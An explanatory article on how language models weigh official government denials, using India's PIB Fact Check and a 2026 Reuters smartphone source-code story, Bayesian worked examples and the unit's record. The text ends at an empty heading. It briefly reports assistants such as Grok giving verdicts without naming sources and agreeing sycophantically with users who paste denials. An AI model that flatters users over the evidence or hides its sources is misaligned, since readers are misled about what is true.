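# How much weight language models should give official government denials

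## What official denials and state fact-checks are, and how they reach a language model

An official denial is a statement by a government or one of its bodies that a claim is false. Ministries and spokespeople have long issued them. More recently, some governments have set up state fact-check bodies, which publicly label claims, often about the government itself, as true, false or misleading. Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Grok, take in both kinds of statement, and people now ask these assistants whether news stories are true. When a government has denied a story, the assistant's answer depends partly on how much weight, if any, it gives the denial.

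A case from India illustrates most of the difficulties. Over the weekend of 10 and 11 January 2026, Reuters reported that India was proposing to make smartphone companies share their source code, the programming instructions that make a phone work, as part of a package of 83 security standards. The reporters relied on four people familiar with the discussions and on confidential government and industry documents, according to the Reuters text in The Star's *India proposes forcing smartphone makers to give source code in security overhaul* (2026). On the Sunday, PIB Fact Check, the account of an Indian government office, labelled the story "fake" on X. According to NDTV's *Fact Check Government*, Reuters stood by its story, and the status of the proposals stayed unclear because nobody had released an official notification or supporting documents. A reader who saw both posts could then tag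 Grok, X's AI assistant, and ask "is this true?" Tens of thousands of X users make such requests each day, according to Mantzarlis's *Who gets Grokked the most?* (2026).

### Kinds of denial

The word "denial" covers statements that commit the speaker to very different things. The source-code story drew several of them within five days.

Before publication, a spokesperson for the IT ministry told Reuters by email that the ministry could not comment further because it was still consulting technology companies on the proposals. An office that declines to comment makes no assertion about the claim. If it would decline whatever the facts were, readers also learn nothing from the refusal, which is why some agencies routinely "neither confirm nor deny" claims. In this case readers could learn a little, because the reply, at least in Reuters's paraphrase, implied that proposals existed.

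By Sunday night the ministry had moved to a flat denial, which rejects a claim entirely. It said that it "refutes the statement" that it was considering seeking source code, but did not elaborate or comment on the documents, according to The Star. The ministry also complained that the news reports had not quoted any statement from smartphone manufacturers, according to The Tribune's *Electronics Ministry refutes reports on smartphone source code demand*. That complaint is about the reports' sourcing and does not address what the government's own documents contained.

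Flat denials are riskier for the issuer than other kinds, because a single authentic memo can show them to be false. Their exact wording still matters, though. In June 2026 several Indian outlets reported that a Finance Ministry press "may be" used to print papers for a repeat of NEET-UG, the entrance examination for medical degrees. PIB Fact Check replied that the ministry "is not printing" them, which addresses the present, although the claim was about the future. The wire story in Prokerala, *Govt calls claims of NEET-UG re-exam paper printing by FinMin 'fake'* (2026), also reports the government as saying that the ministry was not involved. That denial is broader and, if true, would settle the matter.

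PIB Fact Check's post on the source-code story was narrower than the ministry's statement of the same day. The post said the government had "NOT proposed any measure to force smartphone manufacturers to share their source code". The rest of the post, which The Wire's *Union govt refutes report* (2026) reproduces, confirmed that consultations on mobile security had begun and added that no final regulations existed. But Reuters had reported a proposal under discussion, not a final regulation. The only detail the post denies is compulsion. It is compatible with a draft standard that includes source-code review, that officials had already discussed with Apple and Samsung, and that the government might later make compulsory. Lawyers call this form of denial a negative pregnant because it leaves open a lesser version of the claim, as when a defendant who denies owing 500 dollars may well owe 400.

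The India Cellular and Electronics Association, an industry body, played the story down. In Lokmat Times' *Source code talks routine, no new concern in smartphone security discussions* (2026), it describes source-code sharing as part of a long-running consultation, not a new or immediate change in the rules. That account fits the narrow denial fairly well but fits the flat denial poorly, since it is hard to see how officials could consult for years on something they were not considering.

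A "misleading" label is weaker still. PIB defines "fake" as any factually incorrect content about the Government of India, whether spread intentionally or not, and "misleading" as information that is partly true, selective or distorted and presented with intent to deceive. So when PIB calls a claim misleading, it may be conceding part of the claim while also alleging a motive. IANS's *PIB debunks claims on MHA reaching out to Rahul, Priyanka* (2026) reports that the unit applied the label in October 2026 to posts about a stand-off outside Nirvachan Sadan, the Election Commission's headquarters in Delhi. The posts claimed that Home Ministry officials had contacted the opposition politicians Rahul Gandhi and Priyanka Gandhi to end it. The label alone does not establish whether there was no contact or contact for another purpose.

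The last kind of rebuttal includes evidence that readers can check. The Week's *FACT CHECK* (2026) reports that when a doctored video in July 2026 showed Prime Minister Narendra Modi threatening student protesters, PIB Fact Check responded with the original recording. Anyone could compare the two, so readers hardly had to rely on the government's honesty.

A document does not always settle the question, though. On 14 January, MAIT, the association of IT hardware manufacturers, said that a government memorandum of 18 June 2025 overruled any earlier reading of the rules that made source-code sharing mandatory (The Week, *No mandate from govt on source code sharing says MAIT*, 2026). This is better evidence than simply calling a report "fake", because it cites a dated document. But the memorandum was written six months before the December ministry document that Reuters cited, so it cannot show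 what officials were considering in December. According to Reuters's source, MAIT had also asked the ministry to drop the proposal the week before its statement.

### State fact-check bodies and independent fact-checkers

An independent fact-checker is an organisation that checks claims and is not run or directed by the government it covers. The usual standard is IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, the code of the International Fact-Checking Network at the Poynter Institute, an American journalism school. Under the code, the network may not admit an organisation if the state, a political party or a politician controls its editorial work. It may admit one that takes government funds for public service journalism if the network's assessor finds a "clear and unambiguous separation" between the funder and editorial control. The test is therefore editorial control, though state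 funding is a reason to look closer.

By that test, India's unit is plainly a state body. It belongs to the Press Information Bureau (PIB), an office of the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting. The unit's staff are career officers of the government's information service, and it reports to the government's principal spokesperson.

The rules of evidence differ too. IFCN requires its members to check the key elements of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one source is relevant. Members must also disclose the interests of the sources they quote and set out the evidence on both sides in enough detail for a reader to repeat the work. PIB says it uses open government information, technological tools and verification from the government organisation concerned, which for the source-code story was the ministry whose plans Reuters had just described.

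Such a unit could in principle find against the government, since it has a "true" label and might use it to confirm an unwelcome report. However, PIB's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* gives the unit's objective as deterring people who create and spread fake news, and offering the public an easy way to report suspicious information about the Government of India. To rule that the government had misled the public, the unit would have to contradict the spokesperson it answers to.

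In a 2022 study for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, Masato Kajimoto accepts that the subject of an allegation has every right to investigate it, but argues that the result is "fundamentally different from third-party fact-checking" because the goal tends to be to quash unfavourable views. He notes that the Duke Reporters' Lab excludes government-run projects from its count of fact-checkers because they lack independence. The count therefore omits the state services founded in Singapore in 2012, Malaysia in 2017, India and Thailand in 2019, and Vietnam in 2020. Taiwan's government instead shares resources with four private fact-checking organisations and appears to leave their editorial decisions to them.

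State fact-checkers have an advantage in access, since a ministry knows whether it sent a certain order and outsiders mostly do not. In July 2026, PIB Fact Check called fake a media report that the IT ministry had told other ministries not to deploy cybersecurity models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Webindia123, *PIB Fact Check debunks report of MeitY advisory against OpenAI, Anthropic use*, 2026). An independent fact-checker looking into the same report would probably have started by calling the same ministry. But the office that knows the most about an embarrassing order also has the most reason to deny it. An independent fact-checker can still be wrong, but it does not share that motive.

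A model also can't rely on the phrase "signatory to a fact-checking code", because it covers organizations with different entry requirements. GFCN's *Code of Responsible Fact-checking* (2024), which the founders of the Global Fact-checking Network published in Moscow, is open for signature to any blogger, outlet or member of the public who shares the network's principles. Outside assessors evaluate applicants to the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) against 31 criteria.

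### How a denial gets into a model

The slowest route is training. Developers train a model on text, and a denial in that text slightly adjusts the model's internal settings, so the model can later repeat the denial without being given a document that contains it. Alt News' *You know nothing Grok* reports that Grok draws on its training material and on public X posts whose owners have not opted out. Public posts include those from government accounts.

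In retrieval, the assistant searches the web or another collection when the user asks a question, places the documents it finds beside the user's words, and writes its answer from them. Researchers at Stanford and other institutions tested 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims that the American fact-checker PolitiFact had already rated. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* explains that the models struggled by themselves and did better with selected evidence. The improvement depends on who selects the evidence, because a search can also supply a model with evidence that comes mainly from government pages.

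News reports multiply a denial, because outlets republish agency copy and each copy becomes a separate document for training or search. IANS, an Indian news agency, published its story on the Gandhi posts on the evening of 6 October 2026. About eight hours later, the Hindi news site Deshbandhu carried the same government label in *पीआईबी का फैक्ट चेक* (2026), under the byline "agency". A model that met both would have two documents in two languages but only one source for the verdict. Headline wording also affects how the verdict comes across. Prokerala's "Govt calls claims … 'fake'" attributes the verdict to the government, whereas IANS's "PIB debunks claims" presents it as correct.

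Finally, a user can paste a denial into the conversation, or tag the assistant beneath a post that contains one, and the text becomes part of the question. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, reports 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI assistant, on X between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. A user who asks "is this true?" under the Reuters post is asking about the report, while a user who asks it under the PIB post is asking about the denial, so the same finding leads to "true" in one thread and "false" in the other. A user who pastes the denial with approval may also trigger sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user whatever the evidence.

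Whichever of these routes a denial takes, the model may fail to identify who issued it. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (Digital Forensic Research Lab, 2025) analyses about 130,000 posts from the first days of the conflict in June 2025 and reports that Grok had trouble determining whether X accounts belonged to an official Iranian government source.

### Three questions in one

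When a user asks "Is this true?", the answer tends to be a single verdict, but an official denial raises three separate questions: whether the claim is true, whether the answer should mention the denial, and whether the denial should change the assistant's confidence in the claim.

Mentioning a denial takes few words and is nearly always right. A reader of the source-code story would want to know that the government rejects it, even if the rejection were worthless as evidence, because a government's public position is itself a fact about the dispute. But a denial should change confidence in the claim only as far as the likelihood ratio warrants. This ratio is the probability of the denial if the claim is false, divided by its probability if the claim is true. If an office would have labeled the story "fake" whether or not it was true, the label shows only the office's position. Even when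 a denial properly lowers confidence in a claim, the claim may still be true.

The answers that deployed models give do not make these distinctions easy to see. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests for verification that X users sent to Grok in January and February 2026, when the source-code story also ran. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no evidence. Someone who reads "false, according to reports" cannot tell whether those reports are independent inquiries or ten copies of one government post.

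A denial of one detail in a report can affect whether the report is judged "false" or "partly true," the distinction on which verdicts are least stable. Wack and Warren used the model Claude to sort Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined, and had two people sort 100 of them as a check. When Claude and a human coder both chose either true or false, they agreed at least 96% of the time. Across all four categories, agreement fell to 74%, and nearly all the disagreements were over whether an answer counted as mixed. When Perplexity re-examined a sample of the claims that Grok had called mixed, it found that 100 of the 167 it could resolve were accurate. On these figures, "mixed" is often applied to accurate claims, even though it may seem the cautious verdict on a report that a government disputes.

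A careful answer about the source-code story would give Reuters's account and say that it was based on documents and interviews. It would add that the government called the story fake in a post, where it denied planning to force disclosure but confirmed the consultations. The post is decent evidence that no final rule existed in January 2026, which Reuters had never claimed, but much weaker evidence that there was no draft.

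## How to calculate what a denial is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, can put a figure on how strong or weak a denial is. It is easiest to use with odds. A claim that is 80% likely to be true has odds of 4 to 1, since it is four times as likely to be true as false. A claim that is 10% likely has odds of 1 to 9. A denial then changes the odds by a single division:

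odds that the claim is true after the denial = odds before the denial ÷ likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the government would deny the claim if it were false, divided by the probability that it would deny the claim if it were true. If the ratio is 10, the denial cuts the odds that the claim is true to a tenth of what they were. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 4 give a probability of 4/5, or 80%.

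In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom uses the same rule to define good, bad and neutral news. A signal is neutral if it is equally probable whatever the truth is. The likelihood ratio is then 1 and beliefs don't change, as with a denial from an office that denies every damaging report.

To calculate what a denial is worth as evidence, divide how often the office would deny the claim if it were false by how often it would deny the claim if it were true. The first rate is usually high, and the second matters more. A denial is strong evidence when the office tends to issue it only when the claim is false. Strategic requests work in a similar way. According to *Marginal Reputation* (2024), a request from someone better informed persuades only if that person tends to reserve it for cases where complying is in the listener's interest.

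### A bank rumour and two deaths in custody

Two invented cases show how much the results can differ. In the first, a message spreading on phones says that a state-owned bank will block the account of any customer who has not updated their identity papers by Friday. Most such messages are scams, so we give this one a 10% chance of being true. We assume that the government would notice and deny the message 60% of the time if it were false, but only 1% of the time if it were true, because the bank needs its customers to bring in their papers and they would find out on Friday that the denial was false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 60, so a denial lowers the odds that the message is true from 1:9 to 1:540, or a chance of about 0.2%.

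In the other case, a newspaper reports that two men died in police custody, citing hospital documents and named witnesses. Before the interior ministry responds, the report is assumed to have an 80% chance of being true, or odds of 4 to 1. If the ministry would deny the report 95% of the time if it were false and 80% of the time if it were true, a denial is about 1.19 times as likely when the report is false. The denial therefore lowers the odds to about 3.4 to 1, which leaves the report about 77% likely to be true.

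The same government could call both the bank rumour and the custody report "fake". That denial would almost rule out the rumour, but it would lower the probability that the custody report is true by only three percentage points.

The first denial is strong evidence because officials would rarely issue it if the rumour were true, not because it concerns banking. A denial would be much weaker evidence against a rumour that the government will freeze all deposits during a financial crisis. Officials planning a freeze would have a strong reason to deny it until it began, since a warning would start a run on the banks. If they would deny a true rumour half the time, the ratio drops from 60 to 1.2, and the denial only lowers the rumour's probability from 10% to 8.5%.

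### Cheap talk, and why the speaker's interests matter

Economists have a theory of when such statements can carry information. They call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the founding model, in which a better-informed sender sends a signal to a receiver, whose action affects both of them. The sender divides the range of possible facts into bands and reveals only which band the truth falls in. Signals are more informative when the two parties' preferences are more similar.

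For example, suppose the true seriousness of a scandal could lie anywhere from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The public wants to believe the true figure, and the government wants the public to believe a figure 0.1 lower. The public can't rely on exact reports, because if it took official figures at face value, the government would understate them. But it can rely on a coarser message, in which the government says only whether the figure is below or above 0.7. On hearing "below", the public's best guess is 0.35, and on hearing "above" it is 0.85. When the truth is exactly 0.7, the government would like the public to believe 0.6, which is midway between the two guesses, so it gains nothing by switching message. At any other value, it prefers the message that is true. If the government wanted the public's belief to be 0.25 too low, or more, the public could learn nothing from any message.

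If we treat the example as a model of denials, "nothing serious happened" covers most of the range, including some fairly serious events, while an official admission covers only the worst cases. The model also explains the gap between the two invented cases. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of lecture slides, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything if the parties' interests coincide, but if their interests are directly opposed, the parties do no better than if the message had carried no information. The government and the bank's customers both want the customers to know whether their accounts are safe, whereas a ministry whose police have killed two prisoners does not want the public to know.

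A minister whose denial is exposed as false may have to resign, though, so official denials are not quite cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and disclosure by people who can withhold information but can't lie at the other. Most denials fall somewhere between. The more likely and damaging exposure would be, the less often an office will deny something true, and the higher the ratio will be.

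A false denial does not always do a government much harm. Wang and Huang (2021), in *When "Fake News" Becomes Real*, write that governments, particularly authoritarian ones, often deny inconvenient information by calling it fake news or false rumour. Big Think's article on the study recounts how Chinese officials reprimanded Li Wenliang for "spreading rumors" after he warned colleagues about what became COVID-19. He had to sign a statement that his comments were not factual, and after his death the government declared him a martyr. A government may also issue a denial without expecting people to believe it. The political scientist Andrew Little argues in *Fake News, Propaganda, and Lies Can Be Pervasive* that official lies can be common even where they persuade few people.

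### What silence implies

If a denial lowers the probability of a claim, the absence of a denial must raise it. Out of 1,000 reports like the one in the custody case, 800 are true and 200 are false. The ministry denies 640 of the true ones and 190 of the false ones. That leaves 170 reports without a denial, and 160 of them, or about 94%, are true.

The ministry's silence raises the probability by 14 points, while its denial lowers it by only 3. These effects cancel out across all the reports because denials are common and silence is rare. A reader who lowers their estimate after each denial but ignores silence will end up believing too few reports. In the bank rumour example, silence likewise raises the chance that the message is true from 10% to about 22%.

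Silence is informative only if the office knew about the claim, had time to respond and usually responds. An AI assistant's search may also miss a denial that exists. If the search misses 30% of denials, finding none raises the probability that the custody report is true to only about 84%.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

A natural way to estimate these probabilities is from the office's record. Suppose a state fact-check body has published 100 verdicts. Ninety concern scams, such as fake job offers and forged bank notices, and all ninety are right. The other ten concern reports that would damage the government, and five of those are wrong. The body is 95% accurate overall but only 50% accurate on damaging reports. The 50% figure is the relevant one for the custody story, because that story would also damage the government.

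The scams and the damaging reports belong to different reference classes, which are groups of similar past cases used to estimate a source's reliability. An overall accuracy figure mostly reflects the mix of cases. If the body correctly judged another 900 easy scams, its accuracy would rise to 99.5% without any change in how it treats damaging reports. But a narrower class contains fewer cases, which makes the estimate less certain. Five errors in ten verdicts is compatible with a long-run error rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

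Even the right accuracy figure isn't enough to calculate a likelihood ratio. Suppose that all ten damaging verdicts were "fake" labels, and that half of the reports the body denied were true. If such reports are true 80% of the time before any denial, the labels lower that probability to 50%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 4. If they are true only half the time before any denial, the ratio is 1 and the labels provide no evidence. To calculate the ratio, a researcher also needs to know how many true and false damaging reports the body left alone, which lists of its known mistakes seldom include.

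The ninety correct scam verdicts can't distinguish an office that never lies from one that is saving its credibility for a scandal, because both would get the scams right. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. In these models, people benefit from building a reputation by supplying accurate and valuable information, and in some situations they then benefit from exploiting it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise this line of work as showing that early trust-building typically comes before exploitation, which then destroys trust. A verdict that confirmed a damaging report would do much more to distinguish the two kinds of office.

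Sobel's theory also gives the best argument for giving official denials some weight. An office that will need the public's trust next month, in a flood or an epidemic, has a reason not to lose it over a small lie today. This supports believing a body with a good record when it denies something mildly embarrassing. The argument is weakest where the stakes for the government are highest, because a lie may then be worth losing the public's trust.

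Readers could try to keep such an office honest by threatening to ignore it for good after a single lie. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) finds that this threat is not fully credible when the sender is the receiver's only source of expertise, because once a lie has come out, both sides would rather return to cooperation than carry out the punishment. The receiver therefore can't reach the best outcome that a fully credible threat would secure. Readers face this problem with a ministry that alone holds the custody registers. Where reporters have other sources, readers can do without the ministry's statements.

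### Ten copies of one denial

The combined ratio for two denials is the ratio of the first multiplied by the ratio of the second, where the second is calculated assuming the first has already been issued. If a news agency republishes every verdict that the fact-check body issues, the copy was certain to appear whether the claim was true or false, so its ratio is 1 and it adds no evidence.

Counting copies of a denial as independent evidence can cause a large error. A reader who treated ten copies of the custody denial as ten independent denials would raise 1.19 to the tenth power and get about 5.6. That would lower the probability that the report is true from 80% to 42%, when the denial justifies lowering it only to 77%. Language models can make this error because repetition can sway them too.

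Philosophers have worked out a fuller account of doubtful sources. In the model of Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, a measuring instrument is either fully reliable, with probability r, or no better than a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability a whatever the facts are. Put a press office in place of the instrument and a denial in place of the positive report. A reliable office denies every false claim and no true ones, while an unreliable one denies a share a of both. The likelihood ratio is then

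1 + r ÷ ((1 − r) × a)

The ratio is higher when the office is more likely to be reliable, and lower when an unreliable office is more likely to issue denials. The custody figures are consistent with a 15% chance that the office is reliable and, if it is unreliable, a denial rate of about 94% for such reports.

Bovens and Hartmann prove that a second positive report from the same instrument about the same fact always adds some confirmation. Their randomiser makes a fresh draw each time, so agreement between two readings suggests that the instrument is not random. The rule that repeats count once still applies to a press office, because an office that denied a report on Monday does not make a fresh draw on Tuesday. Even if it did, the custody ratio would rise only from 1.19 to 1.20.

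They also find that two reports from one instrument can sometimes confirm a hypothesis more than single reports from two independent instruments (80% against 77% in one of their examples). This happens only when an unreliable source would seldom give a positive report. If it would give one at least half the time, their formula always favours the independent second source. Governments that readily deny damaging reports meet this condition, so a denial from a separate body with its own evidence is worth more than a second denial from the same ministry. Two ministries that rely on the same police memo don't count as independent sources.

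An office's denials become weaker evidence as it denies one well-documented report after another. In the custody case, the report was probably true, so the denial is a reason to doubt the office. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the office is reliable falls from 15% to under 4%. If it then denies a second, unrelated report that is equally well documented, the ratio for that denial is only about 1.04.

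The formula treats unreliable sources as randomisers. Claveau objects to this assumption in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, and the objection is a strong one for governments. The ratio can never fall below 1, so a denial can never make a claim more likely. But an office might ignore silly rumours and rebut the reports that threaten it most, which could often be the true ones. If it denied 30% of false reports and 60% of true ones, the ratio would be 0.5 and its denial would be evidence for the report.

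### Records, details and admissions

A denial that includes something readers can check is different evidence from a bare denial. Suppose the interior ministry releases dated footage and a signed register showing the two men leaving the police station alive. In the earlier example, say the ministry could release such records for 80 of the 200 false reports, and that it releases forged or mistaken ones for 16 of the 800 true reports. The other figures stay the same.

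| Ministry's response | Among 800 true reports | Among 200 false reports | Share of these reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial with records | 16 | 80 | 17% |
| Bare denial | 624 | 110 | 85% |
| No denial | 160 | 10 | 94% |

The records lower the probability that the report is true from 80% to 17%. A bare denial now raises it from 80% to 85%, because a ministry with good evidence against the report would quite often have released it.

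Milgrom's paper contains the general version of this argument. In his persuasion game, a salesman can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them, so the buyer assumes that anything he holds back is unfavourable. A salesman with good facts therefore reveals them, one with slightly worse facts reveals his too so that the buyer doesn't assume they are even worse, and in equilibrium nothing relevant stays hidden. In another version, the buyer can take in only a few facts, so the salesman picks the most favourable and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one shown. The same assumption should apply to the facts left out of a fact-check post that has room for only three.

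The conclusion depends on a strong assumption, which Milgrom states, that the buyer can tell when the salesman is concealing something. Readers often don't know whether footage exists, and a ministry may have innocent reasons to withhold it, such as a pending trial or a family's privacy. If the ministry almost never publishes such records, even when they would clear it, a bare denial again leaves the report at about 77%. So it helps to ask whether this office has released similar records before.

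Specific statements count for more than vague ones for a related reason. "The men were released at 4 p.m. and seen by a doctor at Central Hospital" gives reporters two details to check, which a lying official would prefer not to provide. Wording that avoids an obvious specific statement is a warning sign. PIB Fact Check's narrow denial of the source-code story is an example, because an office that knew of no draft could have said so.

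People seem to respond to evidence in roughly this way. *A War of (Mis)Information* (Huang 2017) reports experiments on rumours and rebuttals with Chinese internet users. According to PoliSciData's summary, general rebuttals reduced belief in specific rumours but rarely restored political confidence fully, and effective rebuttals needed strong evidence or endorsement by widely trusted independent figures. The experiments measured persuasion, which can differ from what the evidence justifies, but here the two match.

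An admission against interest, a statement that hurts the person making it, can be stronger evidence than any denial. Suppose the ministry would admit to the deaths in 5% of cases where they happened and in 0.1% of cases where they did not. An admission is then 50 times as likely if the report is true, so it raises the report's probability from 80% to 99.5%. The same reasoning applies to admissions inside denials, so in PIB Fact Check's source-code post, the confirmation of consultations deserves more trust than the "fake" label. It does not apply to admissions that serve the speaker's interests, as when an official concedes a minor fault to draw attention away from a major one.

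### If nobody knows the probabilities

These percentages are all invented, and real ones are rarely available because nobody has a reliable count of how often a given ministry denies true reports. The useful test is to vary the figures over a plausible range and see whether the answer changes. The table shows the results for the two earlier cases and for a third, in which a newspaper relies on one unnamed source to report that a minister met an arms dealer.

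| Case | Chance true before the denial | Chance of denial if false | Chance of denial if true | Chance true after the denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank rumour | 10% | 60% | 0.1% to 10% | 0.02% to 1.8% |
| Deaths in custody | 80% | 80% to 100% | 60% to 95% | 71% to 83% |
| Minister and arms dealer | 50% | 90% | 5% to 80% | 5% to 47% |

A rough estimate of the likelihood ratio is good enough for the bank rumour and the custody report. For the bank rumour, the ratio ranges from 6 to 600, and readers should disbelieve the message at every value in that range. The custody report remains probably true across its whole range. The arms-dealer story needs a more precise estimate, because its probability after the denial could be anything from very low to almost 50%.

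The likelihood ratio also has an upper limit that requires only one estimate, the chance of a denial if the claim is true. The chance of a denial if the claim is false can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by that estimate. If a ministry would deny a true report of this kind at least half the time, the ratio is at most 2, and a denial can't lower the probability of a report that was 80% likely to below 67%, even if the ministry denies every false report.

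You can also work backwards from a conclusion to the ratio it requires. To bring the custody report from 80% down to 10%, a denial would need a ratio of 36, which means the ministry would have to deny fewer than 3% of true reports of deaths in its own cells. An assistant that answers "false, the government has denied this" makes a similar assumption, even if its developers never chose a number. One that ignores all denials assumes a ratio of 1, which is badly wrong for the bank rumour.

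When the range is wide, a reader who needs a single figure should average the probabilities, not the ratios. If the minister's office in the arms-dealer story is equally likely to be one that denies 5% of true reports or one that denies 80%, the average is 42.5%, which gives a ratio of about 2.1 and leaves the story 32% likely. Averaging the two ratios, 18 and 1.125, would give about 9.6 and leave the story only 9% likely. The correct ratio is much closer to 1.125 because a substantial chance that an office denies nearly everything weakens all of its denials.

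The starting probability often matters more than anything about the denial. Under the same ranges, if the custody report had started at 60% likely, it would end up between 47% and 64%, and if it had started at 90%, it would end up between 84% and 91%. Checking the newspaper's hospital documents would therefore usually improve the answer more than spending the same time refining the ministry's ratio. The starting probability must not already account for the denial. Someone who lowers the report's probability because it quotes the ministry's denial, then lowers it again when the ministry posts the same denial on X, has counted the denial twice.

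## How India's government fact-check unit reaches its verdicts, and its record

PIB Fact Check, the unit that called the source-code story fake, had posted 3,220 verdicts by the end of August 2026. A journalist has used India's freedom-of-information law to find out what one of them was based on.

### From complaint to post

Members of the public can send the unit a claim by WhatsApp, email or a web form, the unit's staff can pick one up themselves, or a ministry can ask for a check. PIB lists this last route in its FAQ. A ministry can therefore request a verdict on an unwelcome news story about itself.

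Staff first decide whether the claim concerns the central government, including its ministries, departments and state-owned companies. They don't check opinions or claims about anything else, such as India's state governments. They then look for the claim on government websites and in press releases, circulars, official gazettes and government social media accounts. For pictures and videos, they also use reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of an image online. After that, they ask the ministry concerned about the claim. According to the 2023 version of PIB's FAQ, the question goes through a PIB officer attached to that ministry.

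Finally, staff choose a label ("fake", "misleading" or "true"), make a graphic and post it on X, Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Telegram and WhatsApp. PIB reserves these public fact-checks for information that "must be busted publicly for the larger benefit of the people". An accurate report that embarrasses a ministry would be unlikely to qualify, since it contains nothing false. In April 2023 PIB put its total at 1,223 fact-checks, of which 1,189 were "fake news busted", according to The Wire. At most 34, or under 3%, were "true" verdicts. People mostly send in messages they already suspect, so the low share isn't necessarily a sign of bias. But readers can't take the lack of a "true" label as a sign that a report is wrong.

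### When the ministry is the accused party

PIB states in the same FAQ that the unit "relies only on official sources of information". It does not use news reports or anything else that private organisations publish, and it does not consult private fact-checkers.

This rule does little harm when staff are checking a bogus welfare scheme, because a newspaper is unlikely to know better than the ministry whether the scheme exists. When a reporter accuses a ministry of wrongdoing, however, the rule excludes most of the evidence for the accusation, such as the reporter's interviews, accounts from victims' families and any leaked papers. Staff can use only what the government has published and the ministry's own answer. A published circular could still contradict the ministry, so a denial is not inevitable, but investigative stories tend to concern drafts, internal memos and spoken orders, none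 of which appear in a gazette.

A 2022 dispute shows how little checking the unit can do before it labels a story. On 30 June that year, The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, reported that the government had moved to make Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, compulsory for children under six who receive food at state-run care centres. The women and child development ministry tweeted that a child's Aadhaar was not compulsory. PIB Fact Check labelled the story "fake" the same day.

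The reporter then filed requests under the Right to Information Act and described the replies in The Wire's *RTI Exposes Government's Fraudulent Fact-Check Mechanism*. PIB answered that it had based the fact-check on the ministry's tweet, and attached a picture of the tweet. The ministry defended its position by citing guidelines it issued on 1 August 2022, a month after the label. When she appealed for more detail, the ministry replied that it had no further information about the fact-check.

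These replies show that the tweet and the "fake" label were a single piece of evidence, but they don't settle whether her story was right. In June the ministry maintained that families could use the mother's Aadhaar instead of the child's, as ThePrint reported at the time, and the August guidelines fit that position. The reporter thinks the ministry had quietly reversed itself after her story, but this is her inference.

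### What the unit mostly checks

The unit's August 2026 data sheet, PIB's *Yearly Fact Checks*, records 275,638 queries between 2 April 2020 and 31 July 2026. PIB classed 79,259 of these as "actionable", which means only that they concerned the central government. The September sheet, PIB's *Yearly Fact Checks* (2026), lists 279,118 queries, 80,409 of them actionable. The unit has published far fewer fact-checks.

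| Year | Fact-checks posted |
|---|---|
| 2019 (from 19 December) | 19 |
| 2020 | 394 |
| 2021 | 285 |
| 2022 | 338 |
| 2023 | 557 |
| 2024 | 583 |
| 2025 | 611 |
| 2026 (to 31 July) | 367 |
| 2026 (to 31 August) | 433 |

That is about one post for every 25 actionable queries. PIB says it answers the other senders directly, and one post can cover many queries about the same message. Nobody outside the unit can check the private answers.

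The number of fact-checks the unit posts also barely changes with the number of queries it receives. A March 2025 reply to the Parliament of India gives 20,684 queries for 2023 and 21,404 for 2024. PIB had counted a total of 119,572 by April 2023, and the December 2025 edition of its *Yearly Fact Checks* puts the total at 252,795. Even if all the 2023 queries arrived after the April count, these figures imply at least 91,000 queries in 2025, more than four times as many as in 2024, while the unit posted 28 more fact-checks than it had that year.

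*Answering queries on welfare schemes is bulk of govt fact-check unit's work* (Dhasmana, 2025), a review for the newspaper Business Standard, found that economic and financial claims, mostly about welfare schemes, made up 36% of the unit's output in 2024. Many of these claims promise an allowance or a prize that the government has supposedly announced. Health claims peaked during the pandemic, at 78 in 2020 and 86 in 2021.

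The unit's recent scam warnings are useful to people who receive such messages. In February 2026 it warned of a forged legal notice in the name of the government's cybercrime centre, and added that agencies never send arrest threats by email or WhatsApp (News On AIR's *Government debunks fake legal notice linked to Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre* (2026)). In May it exposed a fake India Post lottery that led people to suspicious links (News On AIR's *Govt refutes fake message claiming India Post is offering gifts* (2026)). It also flagged an AI-generated video of Prime Minister Modi promoting an investment of 21,000 rupees that would supposedly pay 350,000 rupees a month (News On AIR (2026)). On its Telegram channel, PIB Fact Check has warned students about a message that offers free laptops in return for personal details.

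News On AIR is the government's broadcaster, so its reports add no independent support. But private fact-checkers treat the unit as a usable source on this sort of claim. Newschecker has listed PIB Fact Check among its sources for a verdict on a pandemic-era WhatsApp scam. Even Tiwari, a severe critic, grants in *The embarrassment that is PIB Fact Check* that the unit's debunking of dubious forwarded messages is often useful.

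### Verdicts that were wrong

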